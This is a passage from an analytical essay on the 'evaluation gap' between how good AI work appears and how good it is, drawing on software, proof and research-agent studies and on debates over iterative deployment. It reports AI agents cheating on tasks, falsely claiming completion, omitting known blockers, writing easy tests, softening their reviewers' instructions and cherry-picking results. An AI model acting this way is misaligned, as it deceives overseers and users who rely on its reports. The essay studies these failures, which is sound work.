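One of his observations fits less well. His system let an agent stop only after it printed a sentence such as "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist". Agents sometimes printed the sentence when it was false. He calls that clearly a lie, although elsewhere in the essay he says he hasn't seen these models lie in an obviously intentional way. Perhaps the agents treated the sentence as just the text required to stop, but an observer would find it hard to distinguish that from deliberate concealment.

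Greenblatt's account of the cause is a guess, because he couldn't inspect the training. He also says it is unclear in many of his examples how much is due to misaligned motives and how much to lack of skill. For example, an agent that replaces a difficult requirement with an easier one may not have understood why the original mattered.

### One user's experience and a forecast

Greenblatt is one user with unusually hard tasks, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this. Of the two models he compared, Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete but cheated much more, on some kinds of task well over half the time. That comparison is also uncertain, because around the time Opus 4.6 came out he had begun giving agents tasks that make cheating more likely.

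Where the problems were worst, he designed instructions and AI reviews for the specific problem, which solved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. But reviewers seemed to become worse at judging a project when its agents were already using regular reviews to decide what to do next, because the agents were in effect adapting to the reviews.

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He thought there was about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both estimates are for tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for the models he used. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist where even experts often disagree about the quality of the work, as in some safety research.

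By late November 2026, the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most other alignment tests. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

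OpenAI's summary, relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), refers to "known obstacles", so the models had something to report and weren't sincerely mistaken. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and a headline relayed in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) describes Astra as "twice as likely to hide coding failures", without saying what it is compared with. Both describe the omissions as concealment, but leaving something out isn't necessarily hiding it. An instruction greatly reduces the omissions, which suggests a reporting habit more than a determined effort to conceal.

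The fix may not help developers who use either model outside Codex, because they may not know that they need such an instruction. Users with real projects also usually don't know exactly what the report should mention, whereas a tester who removes a file does.

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most user reactions to Astra were negative. Mowshowitz thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is again one commentator's impression, and of a different company's model, but it resembles what Greenblatt described in April.

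### Changes that pass the tests

Other researchers have measured how much test results overstate the quality of agents' code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. People had already completed these tasks and written tests for them, which the agent couldn't see. The agent's changes passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time.

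METR's staff then read one change for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to go into the project. Four had passed the tests. Only one of those four had a fault in its core logic, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The staff estimated that the changes that had passed would still need 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the human authors had needed for a typical task.

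Because those reviewers didn't run the projects, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

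Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. In either case, a developer who trained or chose a model by its test results alone would have missed flaws that a competent reader could see.

The agents had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures progress among the best models, partly because of flaws in its tests and partly because models may have seen the solutions in training.

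Greenblatt's impression is that the apparent quality of AI work is improving faster than its actual quality. METR has weak evidence for something similar. From older to newer models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores did (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is therefore well established for these models, but it is not clear that the gap was growing.

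Somebody else wrote the tests that METR's agent faced, but tests can be less informative when agents write their own. Greenblatt found that his agents were very reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and tended to write narrow tests that they could be confident of passing.

### How fast developers think they are

People can misjudge AI's help even on something as simple as how long the work took. In early 2025, METR ran a trial whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

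The slowdown finding itself is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers (METR, 2026). For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

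*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to save a lot of time. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. The part of the first trial that still holds is its finding that experienced developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which they could have checked by timing their work. The trial doesn't show that they misjudged the quality of the code.

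### When the code has to grow

METR compared finished changes but didn't follow the projects after the changes were accepted. Untidy code often causes trouble only when somebody has to extend it. Suppose each accepted change makes every later change 1% slower to write. After 100 changes, the next one takes 2.7 times as long ($1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$), but a reviewer looking at a single change would have to notice a 1% difference. The first METR trial couldn't have detected a difference that small either, because its estimate of AI's effect on speed ranged from 2% to 39%.

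Problems sometimes appear within weeks. Carlini, whose 16 agents wrote the C compiler in a single project of a few weeks, reported that new features and fixes frequently broke things that had already worked. However, a compiler is an unusually demanding program.

Developers have begun to measure more than whether code passes its tests. OpenAI advertised "cleaner code style" in its November announcement. The company also reported results on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that rates how fit code is to be merged into a project (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Greenblatt expected this sort of progress because customers notice messy code and companies have a commercial reason to fix it. But many changes that are each fit to merge can together make a program harder to extend over time. To measure that, researchers would have to let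 agents build on their own earlier work over a long series of requests, then compare the result with code that people wrote for the same requests.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The strongest evidence that people can trust code they haven't read comes from formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof was possible.

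The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer generates enormous numbers of inputs, passes them to the library through a small test program, and watches for crashes. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. A proof covers all of them with one general argument.

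EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading memory it shouldn't) or a failed assertion. An assertion is a line that stops a program if some condition is false. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, and to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a family of computer chips.

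| Question about a library | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Can the test program crash on an input under 64 megabytes? | It can't, if the model of the chip and of Linux is right |
| Can a larger input crash it? | Nothing |
| Are functions that the test program never uses safe? | Nothing |
| Does the library compute the right result? | Only what the assertions check |
| Is the library safe on an ordinary PC, which has a different kind of chip? | Nothing directly |

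A proof checker, itself a small program, tests every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or even read it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models, since an invented step does no harm. At the reading speed from the Cisco study of code reviews, one person would need about 200 years of full-time work to read the 180 million lines of proofs reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

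Verification used to be too slow for most software. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code and that the proof established that it does exactly what its specification says for every input.

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have also published a proof for more common hardware. It covers an entire program on x86, the kind of chip in most PCs and servers. Like Anthropic, they worked on the compiled program. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof still holds if the compiler has a bug, because it is about the machine instructions that the compiler produced.

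Proofs like these might well have caught the filename limit in Bun, because Bun crashed when a project exceeded it, but someone would first have had to write a test program that could accept a project with more than 270,272 filenames. The proofs would not have helped with Greenblatt's refactoring. If the old program never crashed, an agent that left it running would have satisfied the property, as would a program that exits immediately without doing anything.

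### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, point out that it can't confirm that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the theorem expresses what people want from the program. If an AI writes the model, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the theorem, either can be wrong without the checker reporting an error.

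Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers and uses a published method called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program. Anthropic's proofs largely avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program itself, but they still depend on correct models of the chip and of Linux.

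The second question is harder to settle by technical means. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a study of systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The researchers gave one system the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the step but specified that $x$ was a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the translated step was a theorem that a checker would accept.

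Every specially trained system in that study silently made corrections of this kind, and the systems best at translating true statements did so most. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the checker accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% of the translations had the same meaning as the original. If training rewards the checker's acceptance, it can favour a weaker theorem that is easier to prove, just as rewarding passed tests can favour code that does only what the tests require. AI reviewers are at best a partial safeguard. In a third study, they missed a quarter of the faulty program specifications.

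AI agents don't always take the shortcut that would be rewarded. Succinct, a company that develops cryptographic software, had Claude verify the mathematics in one of its papers. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the shared definitions had made one theorem weaker than the version in the original paper. Claude proved the stronger version, although the weaker one would have been easier, and the company never caught it taking a shortcut.

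Formal verification still leaves people much less to review. They have to understand a theorem and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof and often shorter than the program. But they have to read these carefully, and they can misunderstand them. Succinct found most of the problems in its project only after building a tool that made the material easier to review.

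## Evidence from AI work in research and mathematics

In mathematics the theorem is often exactly what people want, so a proof leaves fewer questions open than it does in software, if it is valid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on.

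Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only errors found within a day. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research-level problems, that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". Computers can do much of that review when a proof also has a version in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. Some, but not all, of the 372 results had a Lean version.

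### What Lean settles about a proof

One result with a Lean version was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about systems of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, using arithmetic that wraps around at a number $p$, as a clock's does at 12. According to the conjecture, if $p$ is a large enough constant, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. Many results about the limits of approximate solutions follow from it.

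The day after the release, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was "pretty sure" that the proof was right because of the Lean version, although apparently nobody had yet understood it. In *Podcast about the Topic* and earlier posts, Aaronson (2026) describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, went on to study the proof. She found the written version impossible to read without AI help, with claims scattered throughout the paper and citations that were often irrelevant. After studying it for about three weeks with GPT-6 Astra and with colleagues including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, she was giving talks on how the proof works.

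As with verified software, people still have to check that the theorem Lean accepted is the Unique Games Conjecture. For example, the formal statement has to define NP-hardness correctly and fix $p$ before the number of equations. If $p$ could grow with the number of equations, the statement would be a different theorem.

Small differences of this kind are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, including their later versions. Its automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. About 400 of these came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as values that make the supposed theorem false. Many warnings concern the same problem in different versions, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

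Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$, and division by zero gives zero, so a statement can look just like the textbook version but mean something else. In other cases the translator left out part of the question. One problem required a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version contained only the inequality.

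Sometimes the original was wrong, and a faithful translation into Lean would reproduce the mistake. One problem is to find the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$. The stated answer is $x + u\sqrt3 = (2+\sqrt3)^n$, where $u = y - 2x$, but $x$ and $u$ should be swapped. For example, $x = 1$ and $y = 4$ solve the equation and give $u = 2$. Then $u + x\sqrt3$ is $2 + \sqrt3$, while $x + u\sqrt3$ is $1 + 2\sqrt3$, which isn't a power of $2+\sqrt3$.

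The checking software can also have faults. A bug in Lean, fixed in a recent version, let one command report success without producing a theorem that the checker had verified. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will find any such loophole that raises reward. The Lean community has since released a stricter program, Comparator, that limits which axioms and shortcuts a proof may use, though it wouldn't have caught this bug.

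A valid theorem may also fail to contribute to the result people care about. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission of 21 Lean-verified theorems to a shared proof project. None of them was a step toward the project's target, which remained unproved. The submission stated its conditions openly, but someone who judged its progress by the number of verified theorems would have been misled.

As in software, the statements are much shorter than the proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an earlier set of results, from August 2026, whose Lean versions the model had written itself. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, the release listed twelve formal statements, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. The release labeled these statements "agent-reviewed". An expert who knows what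 each theorem should state could presumably review them in days, but most subjects offer no equivalent shortcut.

### Physics answers that were right and marked wrong

A physicist's calculation usually has no Lean version, but other people can compare its final answer with a known one. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess, and collected 50 in fields from fluid flow to black holes. Most adapt a known method to a new case, which would typically take a world expert a day or less. One requires reworking a published five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error a specialist would spot.

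GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they rechecked and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case.

The evaluation gap can also make judges reject good work, which matters more as models improve. Suppose an answer key for 100 problems has four wrong answers, and no model repeats the experts' mistakes. The table compares a model that is actually right 54% of the time, the score of one of the weaker models, with one that is right 98% of the time, as Astra was.

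| | Model right on 54% | Model right on 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked wrong | about 48 | about 6 |
| Of these, answers that are really right | about 2 | about 4 |

Errors in the answer key account for about two-thirds of the stronger model's apparent failures but hardly affect the weaker model's results. If developers used this key to assign rewards in training, they would penalise the stronger model mostly for correct answers, and it could get full marks only by learning the experts' mistakes.

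Chandra and colleagues found the errors because the model and the experts disagreed, which gave someone a reason to look again. If a model had made the same error as an expert, its answer would have counted as correct and no one would have had that reason to recheck it. This is unlikely for numbers so hard to guess, but it is possible because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The researchers also ran each model only once and later found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so a difference of one or two problems between models means little.

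*PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI on theoretical physics, notes that reaching the correct number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. Someone who only needs the number may not care, but the difference matters when the same argument is applied to a new case, because two errors that cancelled in the old case may not cancel in the new one.

Physicists also have to choose a problem, and drop it for a related one if it proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents are poor at this. When asked for new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The researchers say they can't quantify these impressions. That is part of the difficulty, since physicists only partly agree about what makes a problem interesting, and there is no answer key.

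### Papers written by research agents

When agents choose their own experiments and write up the results, a judge has much more to check. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* had nine agents write papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge examined the papers for integrity before considering their scientific merit, and only 21 of the 135 passed.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, although many people would assume that the agents had invented them. For example, a paper might give 91.2% as the accuracy of its new method when that figure came from a run with different settings. The judge's criteria for blatant cheating, such as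 typing results directly into the code, almost never applied.

Misplaced numbers are harder to catch than invented ones. A simple automatic check, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source. Human annotators agreed with the program in 78 of 85 cases where it certified a number. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and the annotators could trace most of the rest. Treating uncertified numbers as false would therefore reject more good numbers than bad ones. An AI model given the same evidence recognised more of the good numbers than the program did, but accepted about three times as many misplaced ones.

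The low pass rate depends on the judge. When the researchers had a different model judge 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed twice as many. But other audits also found serious problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues of the AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers. Five of its twelve experiments failed, and four of its seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In another 2025 study, cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The systems in both studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

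Some papers are misleading even though every number in them is true. In a 2026 study called InnovationEval, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, but chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will then beat the average by about 1.9 points. When the researchers removed the selection that broke their rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The agents' transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice, so these cases are closer to deliberate concealment than copying a number from the wrong file would be.

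### What reviewers miss and what exposes it

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper is unlikely to notice any of this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which auditors had to tell papers with hidden flaws in their methods, some planted and some naturally occurring, from sound ones. Half the papers were flawed, so guessing would be right half the time. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when they also had the records of the work.

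People were missing errors in papers long before AI wrote any. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews controlled trials in which human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors experimenters had put into a manuscript, and training the reviewers helped little. In a 2018 study, researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. A fair comparison would audit AI-written and human-written papers the same way, which these audits mostly didn't do. Journals have relied on human authors' reputations and on later researchers' attempts to use a result. Both work slowly, and they will work worse if the number of papers grows faster than the number of people able to read them.

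Developers can keep a record of everything an agent did, which is an advantage agents have over human authors. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI without human help and stored the plans, code and logs for each. Volunteers reviewed 140 of the papers and judged them weak to occasionally strong, repeatedly criticizing narrow experiments, faulty methods and lapses of integrity. Tang and colleagues also had a separate agent review each plan before the experiment, because an agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it can depart from the plan in ways that are hard to detect later.

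Records help only if someone uses them properly. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce published results. When necessary materials were missing, agents that had the paper sometimes just returned the numbers printed in it. An editor who saw only the matching numbers would have counted that as a successful reproduction. Auditors can also mistakenly reject correct results, as happened with the physics answers.

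Checking worked well in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents wrote two papers and researchers then read all the code and the agents' raw output. Seven of the 11 people asked beforehand expected the agents to pick out flattering results, but the agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Five times, an agent working on part of a project misreported its results, and each time the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, found the problem before the final draft. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens. Both papers would also have broken the conference's page limit, which takes seconds to check.

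### Handing over safety research

AI companies hope to have AI do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Some of this research consists of experiments, which people can audit from code and logs, and some consists of arguments, such as that a training method will still work on systems far more capable than today's. People can't find a mistake in such an argument by reading the logs if the agent faithfully recorded every step and each step seemed reasonable to everyone.

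Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expects that once AI systems are capable enough, people will have to quickly hand over nearly all safety work to them. The systems would then need to be very good at open-ended and confusing questions. In his experience, current systems are worst at these questions, and they seem to barely try on the ones that are hardest to check. He thinks these problems now slow safety work only modestly more than other AI research, but he expects the difference to grow because companies will first fix the faults that make their products harder to sell.

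He calls one possible result "Slopolis", a future in which capable systems do poor work that looks good and may not detect the flaws themselves. Wentworth had put forward an earlier version of this idea in January 2025, arguing that "slop" was more likely to lead to disaster than scheming, in which AI systems deliberately work against their developers. In his scenario, a company asks its first very capable AI how to align a much more powerful one. The AI produces a plan with a flaw that nobody at the company can see, and the company goes ahead. Wentworth concluded that safeguards against scheming, a popular subject of research, wouldn't help with the most likely problem.

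Unseen errors could also accumulate, because researchers build on earlier results. OpenAI's sign error invalidated the paper that contained it and two others. If a safety plan depends on 20 conclusions, each with a 3% chance of containing a serious unnoticed error, the chance that at least one contains such an error is about 46% ($1 - 0.97^{20}$), even though someone might well accept a 3% risk for any one of them.

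AI reviewers may not reduce that risk much. When Greenblatt had them assess his agents' work, their ratings were sometimes surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because runs in which the agents cheated achieved less but looked better. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave those reviewers instructions that made the reviews less critical.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research is more hopeful. He says people can decide whether to rely on a piece of work by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. If a system reasons well on many questions whose answers people know, and they have good evidence that it isn't trying to mislead them, they have some reason to trust it on questions whose answers they don't know. People already rely on doctors and engineers in much this way.

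The main question is whether skill carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. Astra's physics results show how good a model can become at work people can check. If Chandra and colleagues are right about agents' choice of problems, skill at work people can't check can lag well behind, even within the same field.

Anthropic's experiments in 2026 are the most direct evidence that AI can do useful safety research. Claude agents worked on a safety problem whose results a computer could score, and scored much higher than human researchers had. This supports handing AI the problems that have a trustworthy score, of which there may be many. It is weaker evidence about the problems in Greenblatt's scenario, which have no score.

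A few experts with AI help worked out the main ideas of the Unique Games proof within a month, even though it was badly written and used a construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". Perhaps people could come to understand an AI system's safety arguments in the same way, which is a reason for optimism. But Lean had already accepted the Unique Games proof, so when a passage made no sense to Moshkovitz and her colleagues, they had good reason to think that the fault was in the writing. With a safety argument, they would also have to consider that the passage made no sense because it was wrong.

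## What releasing models step by step can and cannot reveal

Developers can release a model, watch what goes wrong and fix the problems before releasing the next one, a practice they call iterative deployment. This could make up for some of the evaluation gap, because use sometimes exposes flaws that reviewers missed. Bun's filename limit, for example, became obvious once the program crashed on large projects.

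OpenAI has argued several times for releasing models step by step. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wanted to release weaker systems before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, so that fewer situations would leave only "one shot to get it right". It preferred quick learning and correction to planning in advance because, in its view, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also expected gradual release to give governments time to make rules and let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were fairly low.

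OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds that laboratory testing can't predict every use or abuse of a model. OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and said it released new systems to a gradually larger group of people. It had already found, after opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

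OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the argument for step-by-step release on how AI progresses. If AI could jump from toy problems to changing the world, developers should treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each model how to make the next one safe. OpenAI had adopted the continuous view, but it warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

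According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the 2025 document because he thought it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That burden of proof matters a great deal for unseen flaws, because they provide no such evidence until somebody notices them.

### From release to confirmation

In iterative deployment, developers release a model, notice a problem, diagnose it, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. Crashes suit this process because users report them, a programmer can trace them to a line of code, and running the same project again shows whether the fix worked. If Bun had silently ignored the extra filenames instead of crashing, users might have had wrong results for months without knowing there was anything to report.

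After a model is released, a flaw is permanently removed only if people notice it and developers then diagnose it, fix it and confirm the fix. Suppose developers succeed at each of their three steps 90% of the time. If people also notice the flaw 90% of the time, the chance of removing it is 66% ($0.9^4$). If they notice it 5% of the time, the chance is under 4%, and perfect work by developers would raise it only to 5%.

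Confirming a fix can be as hard as noticing the problem. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines researchers who change a model's training to make it less deceptive and then find fewer incidents. The model may have become more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at predicting when they would catch it. Even without deception, the change may have replaced noticeable mistakes with less noticeable ones. He wishes AI safety were more like car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one.

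### Error messages that stop appearing

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if they can see its problems and keep fixing them, so researchers should concentrate on cases where this process fails. A sudden jump in capability or a deliberately deceptive system could make it fail, but Wentworth thinks there are simpler and more reliable ways for that to happen.

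In one example, a software executive pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. Programmers can earn the bonus by repairing a fault or by making the program fail without a message, and the dashboard improves either way. Over time the product probably gets worse, because more and more faults go undetected.

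Wentworth thinks RLHF, like the bonus scheme, fixes some problems but also favours whatever people consistently overlook, even in a weak model that has no plan to deceive anyone. He calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. He also expects companies to notice some early problems and train them away without dealing with their causes.

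People can also miss a problem because they never ask about it. Wentworth imagines asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works as promised, and the plans spread around the world, but nobody asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully if asked, but it had no reason to raise the subject. Testing the generator for longer wouldn't reveal the danger, because it would keep working as intended.

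An AI could suggest the missing questions, but people might not be able to judge its suggestions. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and to test the first claim he would have to follow a dangerous recipe from a source he can't trust. This may be too pessimistic, since he could hold a flame to a pinch of captured powder and see whether it explodes. People can sometimes test a warning easily without understanding the theory behind it, but not when the harm takes decades to appear, as with leaded petrol, which Wentworth also discusses.

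Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations create incentives to hide problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology. This is a reasonable answer about extinction, but the objection still has some force for ordinary faults. Companies with bad incentives often make usable products, partly because their customers complain.

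### Between success and failure

Critics said that Wentworth wrongly assumes iterative design either works or fails, when RLHF fixes some problems and hides others. If alignment could turn out to be anywhere from easy to very hard, better methods of correction would help in cases slightly too hard for the existing ones.

Wentworth answered that such cases are very unlikely. Customers complain, engineers report bugs and companies train away the faults they see, whether or not alignment researchers work on RLHF. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that alignment is no harder than $x$. If ordinary correction is enough for difficulties up to $a$ and further research raises the limit to $b$, the probability that the research turns failure into success is $F(b)-F(a)$. Suppose it raises the limit from 40 to 50 on a scale of 100. If all difficulties are equally likely, that probability is 10%. If there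 is a 95% chance that the difficulty is above 50, the probability is at most 5%.

In the same discussion, Wentworth put the chance that iterative design fails to align AGI at close to 100%. The examples in the essay show how it could fail, but they don't justify that much confidence. He also relies heavily on Christiano's distinction between goals people can and can't measure, although Christiano is much less pessimistic.

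Other critics distinguish between fixing problems that appear in a product and running experiments. Unlike the executive, who has only the dashboard, a researcher who plants a fault knows it is there whatever the dashboard shows. Christiano accepts that people may have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He worries more that nothing forces companies to wait for the results. Methods that work in experiments may also fail in real use.

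Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that the approach would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, roughly equal to a team of a thousand very clever people. Yunna is more or less corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown. Its developers can read its reasoning, study its internal activity and set traps for it, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Harms asks whether the developers could gradually make Yunna fully corrigible.

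Harms sees three main dangers: sudden jumps in capability, hidden problems and confusion about what corrigibility is. Harms's rough guess is that the chances of avoiding them are 75%, 50% and 30%, respectively. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is about 11% ($0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$). If the same precautions tend to work against all of them, it could be as high as 30%. Harms calls these figures thinking out loud, and they assume developers far more careful than a company racing its competitors is likely to be.

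Wentworth objected that training on what Yunna writes doesn't select directly for how it thinks. If people reward it for searching its own mind for faults, it may learn to write text that sounds like the result of a search. Harms compared this to teaching algebra, where correct answers don't prove that a student understands, but solving harder problems and explaining the principles is further evidence. Wentworth replied that people who rely on indirect evidence like this usually aren't measuring what they think they are. In his view, some fields avoid the problem because enough of their customers can recognise a fault. If he is right, iterative deployment should work best where the evaluation gap is small.

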